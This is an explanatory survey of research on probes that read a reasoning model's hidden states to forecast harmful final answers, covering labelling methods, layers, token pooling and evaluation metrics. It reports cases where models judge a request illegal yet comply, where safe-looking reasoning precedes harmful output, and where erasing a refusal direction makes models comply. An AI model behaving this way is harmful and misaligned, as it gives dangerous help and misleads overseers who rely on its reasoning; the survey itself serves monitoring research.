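# Forecasting unsafe final answers from a reasoning model's hidden states

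## Reasoning models, unsafe answers and what a probe is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach well known, and the leading AI companies now all use it. Researchers call the written reasoning the chain of thought (CoT) or the reasoning trace. It can run to thousands of words, and nobody knows for certain what the answer will be until the trace ends. If a user asks for help with something harmful, the model may refuse or may explain how to do it. An operator who could predict a harmful answer could stop the run before the model writes it.

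A person or another model can read the reasoning for early signs of an unsafe answer. Another place to look is the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Most of the direct evidence on probes comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and concerns one kind of unsafe answer, compliance with a harmful request.

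### From prompt to final answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. In an ordinary chat model, the first token after the user's prompt begins the reply, so the model has to refuse or comply at that point, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought between two special markers, and whatever follows the closing marker is the final answer. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning, and sometimes to a different answer, on each run.

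Inside the model, each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the path of this vector, the residual stream, as the main route by which information flows through the network. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

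The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step processes the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. It depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a hidden state from the middle of the reasoning contains nothing copied from the final answer, which comes later.

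Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which hidden states to use, because a model produces so many. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. In a model of that size, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 hidden states, or about 131 million numbers.

### What counts as unsafe

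In this research, a final answer is "unsafe" if it gives the help requested in a harmful prompt, and a refusal counts as safe. Researchers run the model on prompts from public collections, such as the roughly 300 in StrongREJECT. Reading thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so an automatic judge, usually a language model, scores them. The StrongREJECT judge, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, receives the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. It returns a number from 0 to 1 that depends on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing its help was. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) turned such scores into two labels with a cut at 0.5.

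Refusal and safety are slightly different things to forecast. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used a vote of four safety classifiers to label whether each final answer was a refusal. Their probes forecast refusal or compliance on both harmful prompts and benign ones, for which compliance is the right outcome. The probes of Chan and colleagues forecast safe or unsafe answers to harmful prompts only.

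The definition also leaves out much unsafe behaviour. A model that deceives its user or seeks power may never comply with an openly harmful request. Chan and colleagues list power-seeking among the behaviours their work did not cover.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

There would be little need to look at hidden states if harmful reasoning always led to a harmful answer and harmless reasoning never did. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this on the DeepSeek-R1 series, which includes R1 and six smaller models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They split each response into its reasoning and its answer, then ran Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, on each part. The percentages pool responses from the whole series.

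| Reasoning | Final answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

A monitor that predicts an unsafe answer whenever the reasoning is unsafe would be wrong about 24% of the time on StrongREJECT. Nearly all of its errors would be false alarms, because 39% of the responses with unsafe reasoning ended in a safe answer. Reasoning can be unsafe even when the answer is safe because a model can hardly consider a dangerous request without describing some of the danger. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request with tricks learned from real users, the same monitor would be wrong about 15% of the time. But its errors would be of a worse kind, because it would miss the 15% of unsafe answers that followed reasoning that had looked safe.

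*Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. On StrongREJECT, 25.2% of responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer, and only 1.3% had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer.

Other data show higher rates of the reverse case, in which the reasoning appears safe but the answer is harmful. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) reports this in 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, across seven reasoning models and two safety datasets. In one example, a user asks a 14-billion-parameter model to simulate cyberbullying messages for research. The reasoning includes a plan to avoid content that is actually harmful, but the answer contains messages urging suicide. In a much weaker example, a smaller model is asked for prank-call ideas, plans to keep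 them harmless, and then suggests posing as a stranded hiker in need of help. The automatic judge marked that answer as harmful, which is debatable, and the 3 to 12% includes cases like it.

The rates drop sharply when the prompts are milder and the threshold for harm is higher. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 41,000 prompts each against twenty safety principles, and counted reasoning or an answer as unsafe only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm on some principle. For 13 of the 15 models, both kinds of mismatch stayed below 1%. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had unsafe reasoning with a safe answer in 0.08% of cases and safe reasoning with an unsafe answer in 0.11%, and the figures for Gemini-Pro-3.1 were 0.49% and 0.20%. Safe reasoning with an unsafe answer was the more common mismatch in six of the models, including Claude-Sonnet-4.5, so the lopsided pattern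 of the DeepSeek series does not hold for every model.

The judges' mistakes affect all of these numbers. Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of Jiang and colleagues' 272 test responses, so its error rate was several times larger than the 1.7% cell in their table. Yun and colleagues tested six judges against human annotators, and all six were 5 to 24 percentage points less accurate on reasoning than on answers. Llama-Guard labelled about 80% of the reasoning traces in that test correctly, so mislabelling may account for much of even the 22.4% cell. The exact rates are therefore not very reliable, but the evidence that mismatches happen is much stronger, since anyone can read individual cases. In one case from Chan and colleagues, a small open model, s1.1, wavers over a StrongREJECT prompt, concludes that the task is illegal, and then gives the instructions anyway.

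Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when its text does not match what the model goes on to do or what drove its answer. A monitor that relies only on the text can make errors because of this mismatch. How much its accuracy suffers in practice depends on the monitor, and a probe is worth using only if it outperforms good text monitors.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what each layer of a neural network makes available. The network stays frozen. The researcher records its hidden states on many examples, attaches a label to each, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. For unsafe answers the usual form is logistic regression:

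P(unsafe | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the bias, a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1.

Take a toy model whose hidden states have three numbers instead of thousands. Let the weights be w = (1.5, 0.5, 0.9) and the bias b = −1.4, and let the hidden state at some point in the reasoning be h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0). Then

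w·h = 1.2 − 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4

w·h + b = 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0

P(unsafe | h) = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73

The probe estimates a 73% chance of an unsafe answer. If the third number had been 0 instead of 2.0, the total would have been −0.8 and the estimate 31%.

Training fits w and b to examples with known outcomes. Each example gets a penalty of −log P if the answer was unsafe and −log(1 − P) if it was safe, using the natural logarithm. The hidden state above would get a penalty of 0.31 if the answer was unsafe and 1.31 if it was safe. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total penalty over all examples, often with an added penalty for large weights to discourage overfitting. For a 4,096-number hidden state, this means fitting 4,097 numbers, compared with billions in the model.

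The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Earlier work gave reason to expect such a direction for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, none of which wrote a chain of thought. They subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Erasing the resulting direction from the residual stream made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. In Qwen 7B, editing the weights to remove the direction raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 7.0% to 79.2%. In Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, the share rose from zero to 22.6%.

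*Minionese* (2026) summarises two follow-ups from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds geometrically distinct directions for them. In four reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically reduced the models' performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

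A probe finds a correlation between hidden states and behaviour, so even a good probe does not by itself show that those states cause the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues had causal evidence because they changed the hidden states and saw the behaviour change. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, and that the model may not use it. Forecasting needs only a correlation, but preventing the unsafe answer by pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction requires a causal link.

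### How to score a probe

A probe outputs a probability, and an operator who wants an alarm has to choose a threshold. Suppose a probe watches 1,000 runs, of which 200 end in an unsafe answer, and the chosen threshold gives these invented counts:

| | Answer was unsafe | Answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 80 |
| No alarm | 40 | 720 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the probe catches, 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 160 of 240, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, 80 of 800, or 10%.

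The plain accuracy of 88% is only modestly better than the 80% a probe would score by never raising an alarm. Some papers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which here is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

An F1 score means little unless the reader knows which class is treated as positive. The same table gives an F1 of 0.73 when unsafe answers are the positive class and 0.92 when safe answers are. Chan and colleagues treat safe as the positive class because safe answers were rarer in their data, where up to 75% of examples were unsafe.

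AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose the unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and the safe cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unsafe case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

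The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) also covers all thresholds, but it tracks precision against recall, so it depends on how common the positive class is. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positives, so Chan and colleagues' baseline, which labels answers safe at random in proportion to how often they are safe, gets only 27.0 out of 100 for the model s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT. A PR-AUC of 50 would be well above chance in that case, even though an AUROC of 0.5 is always chance level.

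### The forecasting question

Suppose the reasoning has n sentences, and the monitor is given the prompt and only the first k of them. It then predicts whether the model's final answer, which comes after the other n − k sentences, will be safe or unsafe. Chan and colleagues call k the prior and n − k the foresight. For example, a forecast made after 20 sentences of a 70-sentence trace has a foresight of 50. At k = 0 the monitor has only the prompt, and at k = n it has all of the reasoning but not the answer.

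The prediction target is always whether the final answer is safe. If the model works through a poisoning in detail and then declines to help, the run counts as safe, and a probe that predicted an unsafe answer would be wrong.

A probe could also reach a high AUROC over a mixed set of prompts just by recognising the prompt, without detecting anything specific to the run, because some prompts nearly always produce refusals and others nearly always produce compliance. A within-prompt comparison is a stricter test. It checks whether the probe ranks runs that ended in harmful answers above other runs of the same prompt.

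## How the training labels are made

A probe learns to use features of the hidden states that predict its training labels. If each hidden state is labeled by whether the final answer was harmful, the probe can use anything that tends to accompany harmful answers, including the topic of the prompt, its wording and the length of the reasoning. Two probes with the same formula and the same model can therefore measure different things if their labels differ. Researchers have taken labels from answers they force the model to give partway through its reasoning, from the answers it gives when it finishes, and from existing datasets of harmful and harmless text.

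### Cutting the trace and regenerating the answer

StrongREJECT has only 313 prompts, which is few for training a classifier on thousands of numbers. Chan and colleagues got many examples out of each prompt with the following procedure:

1. Run the model on a harmful prompt with a fixed thinking budget, between 500 and 8,000 tokens, and save the whole chain of thought.
2. Split the chain of thought into its n sentences.
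3. Keep only the first i sentences and have the model write a final answer from there. Do this for every i from 1 to n.
4. Pass each answer to the judge that comes with the benchmark, which labels it safe or unsafe.

Each prompt yields one triple of partial reasoning, answer and label for each sentence of the model's reasoning. The probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of that sentence. With a 500-token budget, the model s1.1-7B wrote about 33 sentences per prompt, so the 313 prompts yielded 10,263 examples. With a 4,000-token budget, they yielded 74,926.

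Most of these labels describe answers the model gives only when its reasoning is cut short. For example, a model might refuse if it is cut off after sentence 20 of a 70-sentence trace, but comply if it reasons to the end. The hidden state at sentence 20 can then correctly be labeled "safe", for the answer the model would give now, or "unsafe", for the answer it will give when it finishes. An operator who wants a forecast needs the second label. The first helps in deciding whether to end the reasoning early and take the answer the model has ready.

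Answer-now labels differ from final-answer labels only in runs where the model's reasoning after the cut changes whether its answer is safe, and those are the hardest runs to forecast. If such runs are rare, a probe trained on answer-now labels can still forecast well. Chan and colleagues trained probes on each kind of label and tested both against the final answer.

A single regenerated answer is also a noisy label. If the model would refuse half the time from a given cut, chance decides the label. In a separate experiment on four other models, Ri and colleagues sampled eight answers from each cut and recorded the share that were refusals, which gives a graded label. Their variance figures imply that two answers from the same cut, one fifth of the way through the reasoning, would disagree at most about 11% of the time. One answer per cut is therefore usually enough, except on prompts where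 the model's answers are split between refusing and not refusing.

### Voting on the answer the model gives

For their probes, Ri and colleagues generated one completion per prompt and labelled only the final answer. They let the model finish reasoning on its own, except in fewer than 1% of cases, where they forced the reasoning to end at 16,384 tokens. Four classifiers (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard) voted on each answer. Three or four votes for refusal made it a refusal, and a 2–2 tie counted as compliance. Every hidden state in the trace received the final answer's label.

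This method yields only one label per trace, so it needs far more prompts. Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones. The benign prompts come from collections designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and many are innocent requests that contain alarming words. The harmful prompts are also difficult. Most come from WildJailbreak, on which the four models complied 23 to 86% of the time. On AdvBench, an older collection of blunt harmful requests, they complied only 3 to 12% of the time, which leaves few unsafe answers to learn from.

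### Borrowing labels from a dataset

Chrabąszcz and colleagues asked whether probes can be trained without having the model generate answers. For one set of probes, the model reasoned and answered, WildGuard labelled the answer, and the probe received the hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning. For another set, they inserted already labelled prompts and responses from a public dataset into a fixed template. The template introduces a conversation, includes a warning that the response may be harmful, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". The model only reads this text, and the probe learns to predict the dataset's label from the resulting hidden states.

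They tested how well both sets of probes could forecast whether the model's real answers would be harmful. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and benign requests. The table gives the AUROC for probes that take the maximum over all tokens.

| Model | Template labels | Own-output labels |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.945 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.966 | 0.968 |
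| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.817 | 0.934 |

On the first five models, a probe trained on the template labels scores within 0.03 of one trained on the labels that take more work to produce. On the two Gemma models, it scores 0.10 and 0.12 lower. That gap depends on how the probe combines tokens. With an average instead of the maximum, the template probe scores 0.02 lower than the other probe on the larger Gemma model and 0.02 higher on the smaller one.

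Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that their probes extract the concept of harmfulness and do not merely fit the format of the training text. That seems right, but the probes may not be forecasting the model's answer. Every template example already contains the response, so the probe learned to detect harmful content without having to predict a response. On WildGuardMix, a detector of harmful content will look like a good forecaster because harmful answers come mostly from harmful prompts. The near-parity in the table is good evidence that template labels are enough for a mixed stream of requests, but much weaker evidence that a template probe can distinguish the harmful requests the model will refuse from those it will comply with.

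The difference matters because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), pushing hidden states along the first could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the second tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the score of any such probe as a mixture:

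score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

Judgment is how harmful the request appears from its features, and plan is the model's tendency to refuse it. Well-aligned models mostly refuse harmful requests, so the two are correlated, and we can't infer the sizes of a and b from a good score against harm labels. Mishra and colleagues want a small b so that their detector still works when the model wrongly decides to comply, but someone forecasting the answer wants a large b.

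### When topic stands in for behaviour

In an extreme, invented example of this confusion, a probe recognises only harmful topics. Given five harmful prompts and five benign ones, it gives every harmful prompt a refusal score of 0.9 and every benign prompt 0.1.

| Prompts | Cautious model | Careless model | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful | Refuses | Refuses | 0.9 |
| 2 harmful | Refuses | Complies | 0.9 |
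| 1 benign | Complies | Refuses | 0.1 |
| 4 benign | Complies | Complies | 0.1 |

The cautious model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the benign ones. The probe has no information about the model, yet it correctly ranks all 25 pairs of one refusal and one compliance, for an AUROC of 1.

The careless model refuses four times and complies six times, which gives 24 pairs of one refusal and one compliance. The probe ranks 12 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly, and ties on the other 10. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. This score is not good evidence that the probe can forecast unsafe answers, because its AUROC is exactly 0.5 among the harmful prompts alone, and it assigns a high probability to refusal in both cases where the model gives harmful help.

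Harm and refusal labels can be identical in real training sets. Latent Guard, a monitor built on a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction, is trained on 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. These labels therefore cannot determine whether the probe learns to detect harmfulness or refusal.

A probe may learn how prompts are phrased rather than what they are about. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones in ordinary chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became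 one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92% of the rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probes regained most of their accuracy. To a large extent, they had learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets. These probes classified prompts rather than forecasting answers, but a forecasting probe trained on a mixture of such datasets could take the same shortcut.

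The simplest remedy is to use only harmful prompts, as Chan and colleagues did. Ri and colleagues kept benign prompts but also reported AUROC within each pool. Mixing the pools can inflate AUROC. A probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.971 on the mixed prompts, while the within-pool scores for all four models ranged from 0.840 to 0.948. Neither approach fully removes the problem, because models refuse some kinds of harmful request much more readily than others, and a probe can learn which kinds.

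Splitting the data by prompt prevents a related leak. The cut-and-regenerate method produces dozens of near-identical examples per prompt. For instance, the hidden states after sentences 12 and 13 come from the same prompt and usually have the same label. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing the training example. Chan and colleagues therefore tested on prompts that were absent from training. Paraphrases can cause the same leak, so *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) splits the source prompts before creating paraphrases and translations. Because examples from the same prompt are so similar, 10,263 examples from 313 prompts provide much less information than 10,263 independent ones.

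Comparing traces within the same prompt is the strictest remedy, because a classifier that uses the prompt alone can score only 0.5. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 170 pairs of a safe and an unsafe trace that share a prompt. Such pairs are hard to collect because a model gives the same kind of answer to many prompts every time. The hidden states came from running the text of each trace through the model under study, but that model did not write all of the traces, so some of the states belong to reasoning it might never have written. Even with matched prompts, a classifier can use other shortcuts, such as a difference in length between safe and unsafe traces.

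Mishra and colleagues found a way to hold the prompt fixed without needing two outcomes from one model. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered, between 115 and 317 for each pair. On those prompts they measured how well A's probe ranked A's refusals (π_AB) and how well B's probe ranked B's refusals (π_BA), both as AUROCs, and combined them:

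Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Every prompt A refused is one that B answered. If both probes depended only on the prompt and gave the same scores, any success in predicting A's refusals would be matched by an equal failure in predicting B's, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means the probes contain something specific to each model's own behaviour. For comparison, the probability a model assigns to opening its reply with a refusal word scored 0.45 to 0.49. The test covered 15 models, all either chat models or models with reasoning switched off, but it doesn't require reasoning to be absent and would suit reasoning models just as well.

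### Judge errors and uneven classes

The accuracy of the labels also depends on the judge. If a judge mislabels 10% of answers at random in a balanced test set, even a perfect probe will appear to have an AUROC of 0.90. Systematic mistakes are harder to notice, because a probe trained and tested on the same judge's labels can learn to reproduce the mistakes and score higher for it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues list WildGuard's errors among their study's limitations. Their own-output probes were trained and tested on WildGuard's labels, which may explain some of those probes' small lead over the template probes.

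Mishra and colleagues found a case where labelling errors made a probe look better than it was. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. At the same false-alarm rate, probes that read the hidden state just before the reply flagged 44% of harmful prompts, whereas the models refused 32%. Part of that gap came from replies that declined in words missing from the list or gave a sanitised answer. These replies were wrongly labelled as compliance, although the model had not really complied.

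Some answers are neither refusals nor useful help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives separate labels to uncertain answers and to those that degenerate into repetition, and counts them as neither refusal nor compliance. It counts usable harmful help as compliance even if the answer includes warnings or breaks off partway. With only two labels, uncertain and repetitive answers must be put in one class or the other, and the methods above can give the same answer opposite labels. A rambling answer with no usable content would probably fall below Chan and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 and count as safe, but it would count as compliance under Ri and colleagues' method if their four classifiers detected no refusal.

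The classes are often uneven as well. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts and refused 6% of their main benign set, so a probe that always predicted compliance would be right most of the time on either set. Chan and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer class in training. The usual formula multiplies each example's penalty by N / (2 × N_class), where N is the number of examples and N_class is the number in its class. If 75% of the examples are unsafe, each safe example gets a weight of 2 and each unsafe one a weight of 0.67. With these weights, a probe output of 50% corresponds to about a 75% chance of an unsafe answer in the original data.

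Ri and colleagues dealt with imbalance by choosing the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of negative cases not flagged, minus 1. This is equivalent to maximising balanced accuracy. They chose each threshold on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, so no example influenced the threshold applied to it.

### Labels for single sentences

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence of the reasoning, whereas all of the methods above label an answer. It covers 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four open models. Each sentence gets one of 16 labels for its role. Some roles move the model towards harm, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, assigning the user a benign motive or breaking a harmful task into steps. Others resist harm, such as citing a relevant law, and the rest are neutral. About 69% of the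 sentences move towards harm and 8.5% resist it.

Eight people labelled the first 691 sentences, from 13 traces. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.74 in one group of annotators and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset for $22.38. As a check, Kakkar and colleagues showed that the 16 labels occur in nearly the same proportions in the human-labelled and model-labelled sets. This is a weak test, because the model could match the proportions and still mislabel many sentences.

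Labels like these can show where a trace turns harmful, which a single label for the answer cannot. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful execution, such as planning the task or supplying technical details, the five preceding sentences contained no caution or excuses for going ahead. Linear probes detected broad distinctions much more easily than fine ones. Their F1, averaged over the classes, was above 0.85 for separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.46 and 0.50 for all 16 labels.

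HarmThoughts alone is not enough to train a probe to forecast the final answer. Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that an earlier dataset had marked as harmful or partly harmful, so there are no safe traces for comparison, and the labels do not record the model's final answer. However, some labels depend on what comes later. A sentence noting that an activity is illegal is labeled as acknowledging risk if the model goes on to refuse, and as "performative safety" if it goes on to comply. The annotators could read ahead to see which happened, but a probe that reads only the hidden states up to that sentence would have to predict it.

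## How the hidden states are read

A long reasoning trace produces millions of numbers, and a probe has to turn them into one score. Its designer chooses which layers and tokens to use, how to combine them, and what kind of classifier to fit. Chan and colleagues took the simplest option at nearly every step, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues built a much larger probe.

| | Chan and colleagues | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
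|---|---|---|
| Layers | The last one | Every second layer from partway up, 12 to 14 in all |
| Tokens | The last token of each sentence | Every token of the prompt and the reasoning |
| Combining tokens | None | Maximum |
| Classifier | Logistic regression on 50 numbers | A small neural network for each layer, 46 to 86 million parameters in total |

### Which layer

In the lowest layers, a hidden state holds little more than the current word. At the top, the model is about to turn it into a prediction of the next word. Information about where a response is heading should therefore be easiest to find in the middle layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate probe to each layer of a 32-layer model. With pooling, the AUROC was 0.64 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.95 at layer 13. It stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 up to layer 26, then fell to 0.91 at the last layer.

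Other researchers have also used layers below the top. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that flag conversations in which significant harm is possible. They chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used layer 48 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B to detect harmful responses. Chan and colleagues used the last layer and left where the signal arises to future work. If their models resemble the 32-layer one, their results understate how well a linear probe can do.

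A probe can also use several layers at once. Chrabąszcz and colleagues skip every other layer because neighbouring layers hold much the same information. Each remaining layer l gets its own score s_l, and training finds a weight α_l for each:

P(unsafe) = σ(α_1 s_1 + α_2 s_2 + … + α_L s_L + c)

The combined probe matched or slightly beat the best single-layer probes. Its main advantage is that nobody has to search for the best layer again for each new model or behaviour.

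### One token or many

Attention carries information forward, so the last token's hidden state can draw on everything before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats that state as a kind of summary. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues, however, that the model compresses and filters the context at each token, so pooling over many tokens can recover information that no single token retains.

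Suppose a toy probe gives four successive tokens the scores −0.5, 2.1, 0.2 and −1.8, with higher meaning more likely unsafe. The usual rules for combining them give very different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Keep only the final score | −1.8 |
| Mean | Average all four | 0.0 |
| Maximum | Keep the highest | 2.1 |
| Rolling, window of 2 | Highest of the averages 0.8, 1.15 and −0.8 | 1.15 |
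| Attention, weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | Weighted average | 1.07 |

The mean uses every token but dilutes a signal that appears in only a few. For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states, then scoring the average, gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores (before applying σ), because w·h + b is linear in h. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token first, making it possible to see which words raised the overall score.

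Taking the maximum score preserves a brief signal, but a single outlier token can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, rolling pooling averages the scores in a short window that slides along the text and keeps the highest average, so a signal has to last for several tokens to count. Guan and colleagues used a window of 16 tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues used 40.

In attention pooling, training decides how much each token counts. The probe learns two vectors, q and v. The first sets the weights and the second the scores:

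a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_i exp(q·h_i)

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t) + b

Each new token changes all the weights, but the score can be updated without another pass over the whole trace. This is because the score (apart from b) is a ratio of two sums, and each new token adds one term to each sum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a way to run such probes during generation with little compute. Its version first passes each hidden state through a small shared network and then uses several pairs of q and v.

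No single pooling rule is best in every setting. McKenzie and colleagues compared six on Llama-3.3-70B. Attention pooling did best overall, but only slightly better than the mean, and the mean did best when training data were scarce. The last token was consistently poor. But *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, found the last token best for environmental themes and the maximum best for the other two. Attention pooling needs enough examples of the rare class to learn which tokens matter. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did consistently worse than the mean on unbalanced data.

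How often a probe is checked also affects its accuracy. When Guan and colleagues scored complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model, the mean, last-token, rolling and attention probes all had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982. They then scored responses every 32 characters and raised an alarm the first time the score crossed a threshold. The last-token probe caught 62% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 14.5% of safe ones, while the rolling probe caught 91% with false alarms on 1.7%. With repeated checks, a score that fluctuates is more likely to cross the threshold by accident, and setting the threshold high enough to prevent this makes the probe miss harmful responses.

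### Why one token was enough in one study and not in another

Chan and colleagues' single-token probe outperformed the text monitors they tested, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that pooling is necessary. They tested seven models with four kinds of training data, and the last-token probe was the worst of the three probes in all 28 combinations. The table gives the AUROC on WildGuardMix test prompts, averaged over the seven models.

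| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own outputs | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Dataset conversations in chat format | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Template with prompt and response | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Template with response only | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| All four | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.925 |

Without pooling, the probability also moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, often swinging between extremes.

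The maximum-pooled probe used neural networks, whereas the mean-pooled and last-token probes fitted a simpler Gaussian classifier to each layer. The difference in classifier could therefore explain the small gap between maximum and mean pooling, but not the large gap between mean pooling and the last token. An earlier abstract by Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that mean pooling was close to random too, but a rounding error caused that result. The classifier subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, and the 16-bit format they used could only represent values 8 to 16 apart. With 32-bit numbers, mean pooling performed almost as well as maximum pooling.

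The training data explain much of the disagreement. A last-token probe trained on one kind of token may fail on another. In the template data, that token comes at the end of a fixed phrase, "The above content is", but the probe is then applied to the end of a reasoning trace. With this training, its AUROC is 0.216 below the maximum-pooled probe's, compared with 0.105 when both probes train on the model's own outputs. Chan and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training and testing on the ends of sentences in the model's own reasoning.

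Two other results fit this explanation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and then applied them to every token with maximum pooling. This mismatch in the other direction lowered performance in every case. Guan and colleagues applied probes trained on complete responses to reasoning traces that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote before answering. The last-token probe's score fell from 0.972 on complete responses to 0.432, slightly worse than guessing. The rolling probe did best, at 0.696. This was a harsh test because the hidden states came from running the smaller model's text through Qwen2.5-32B.

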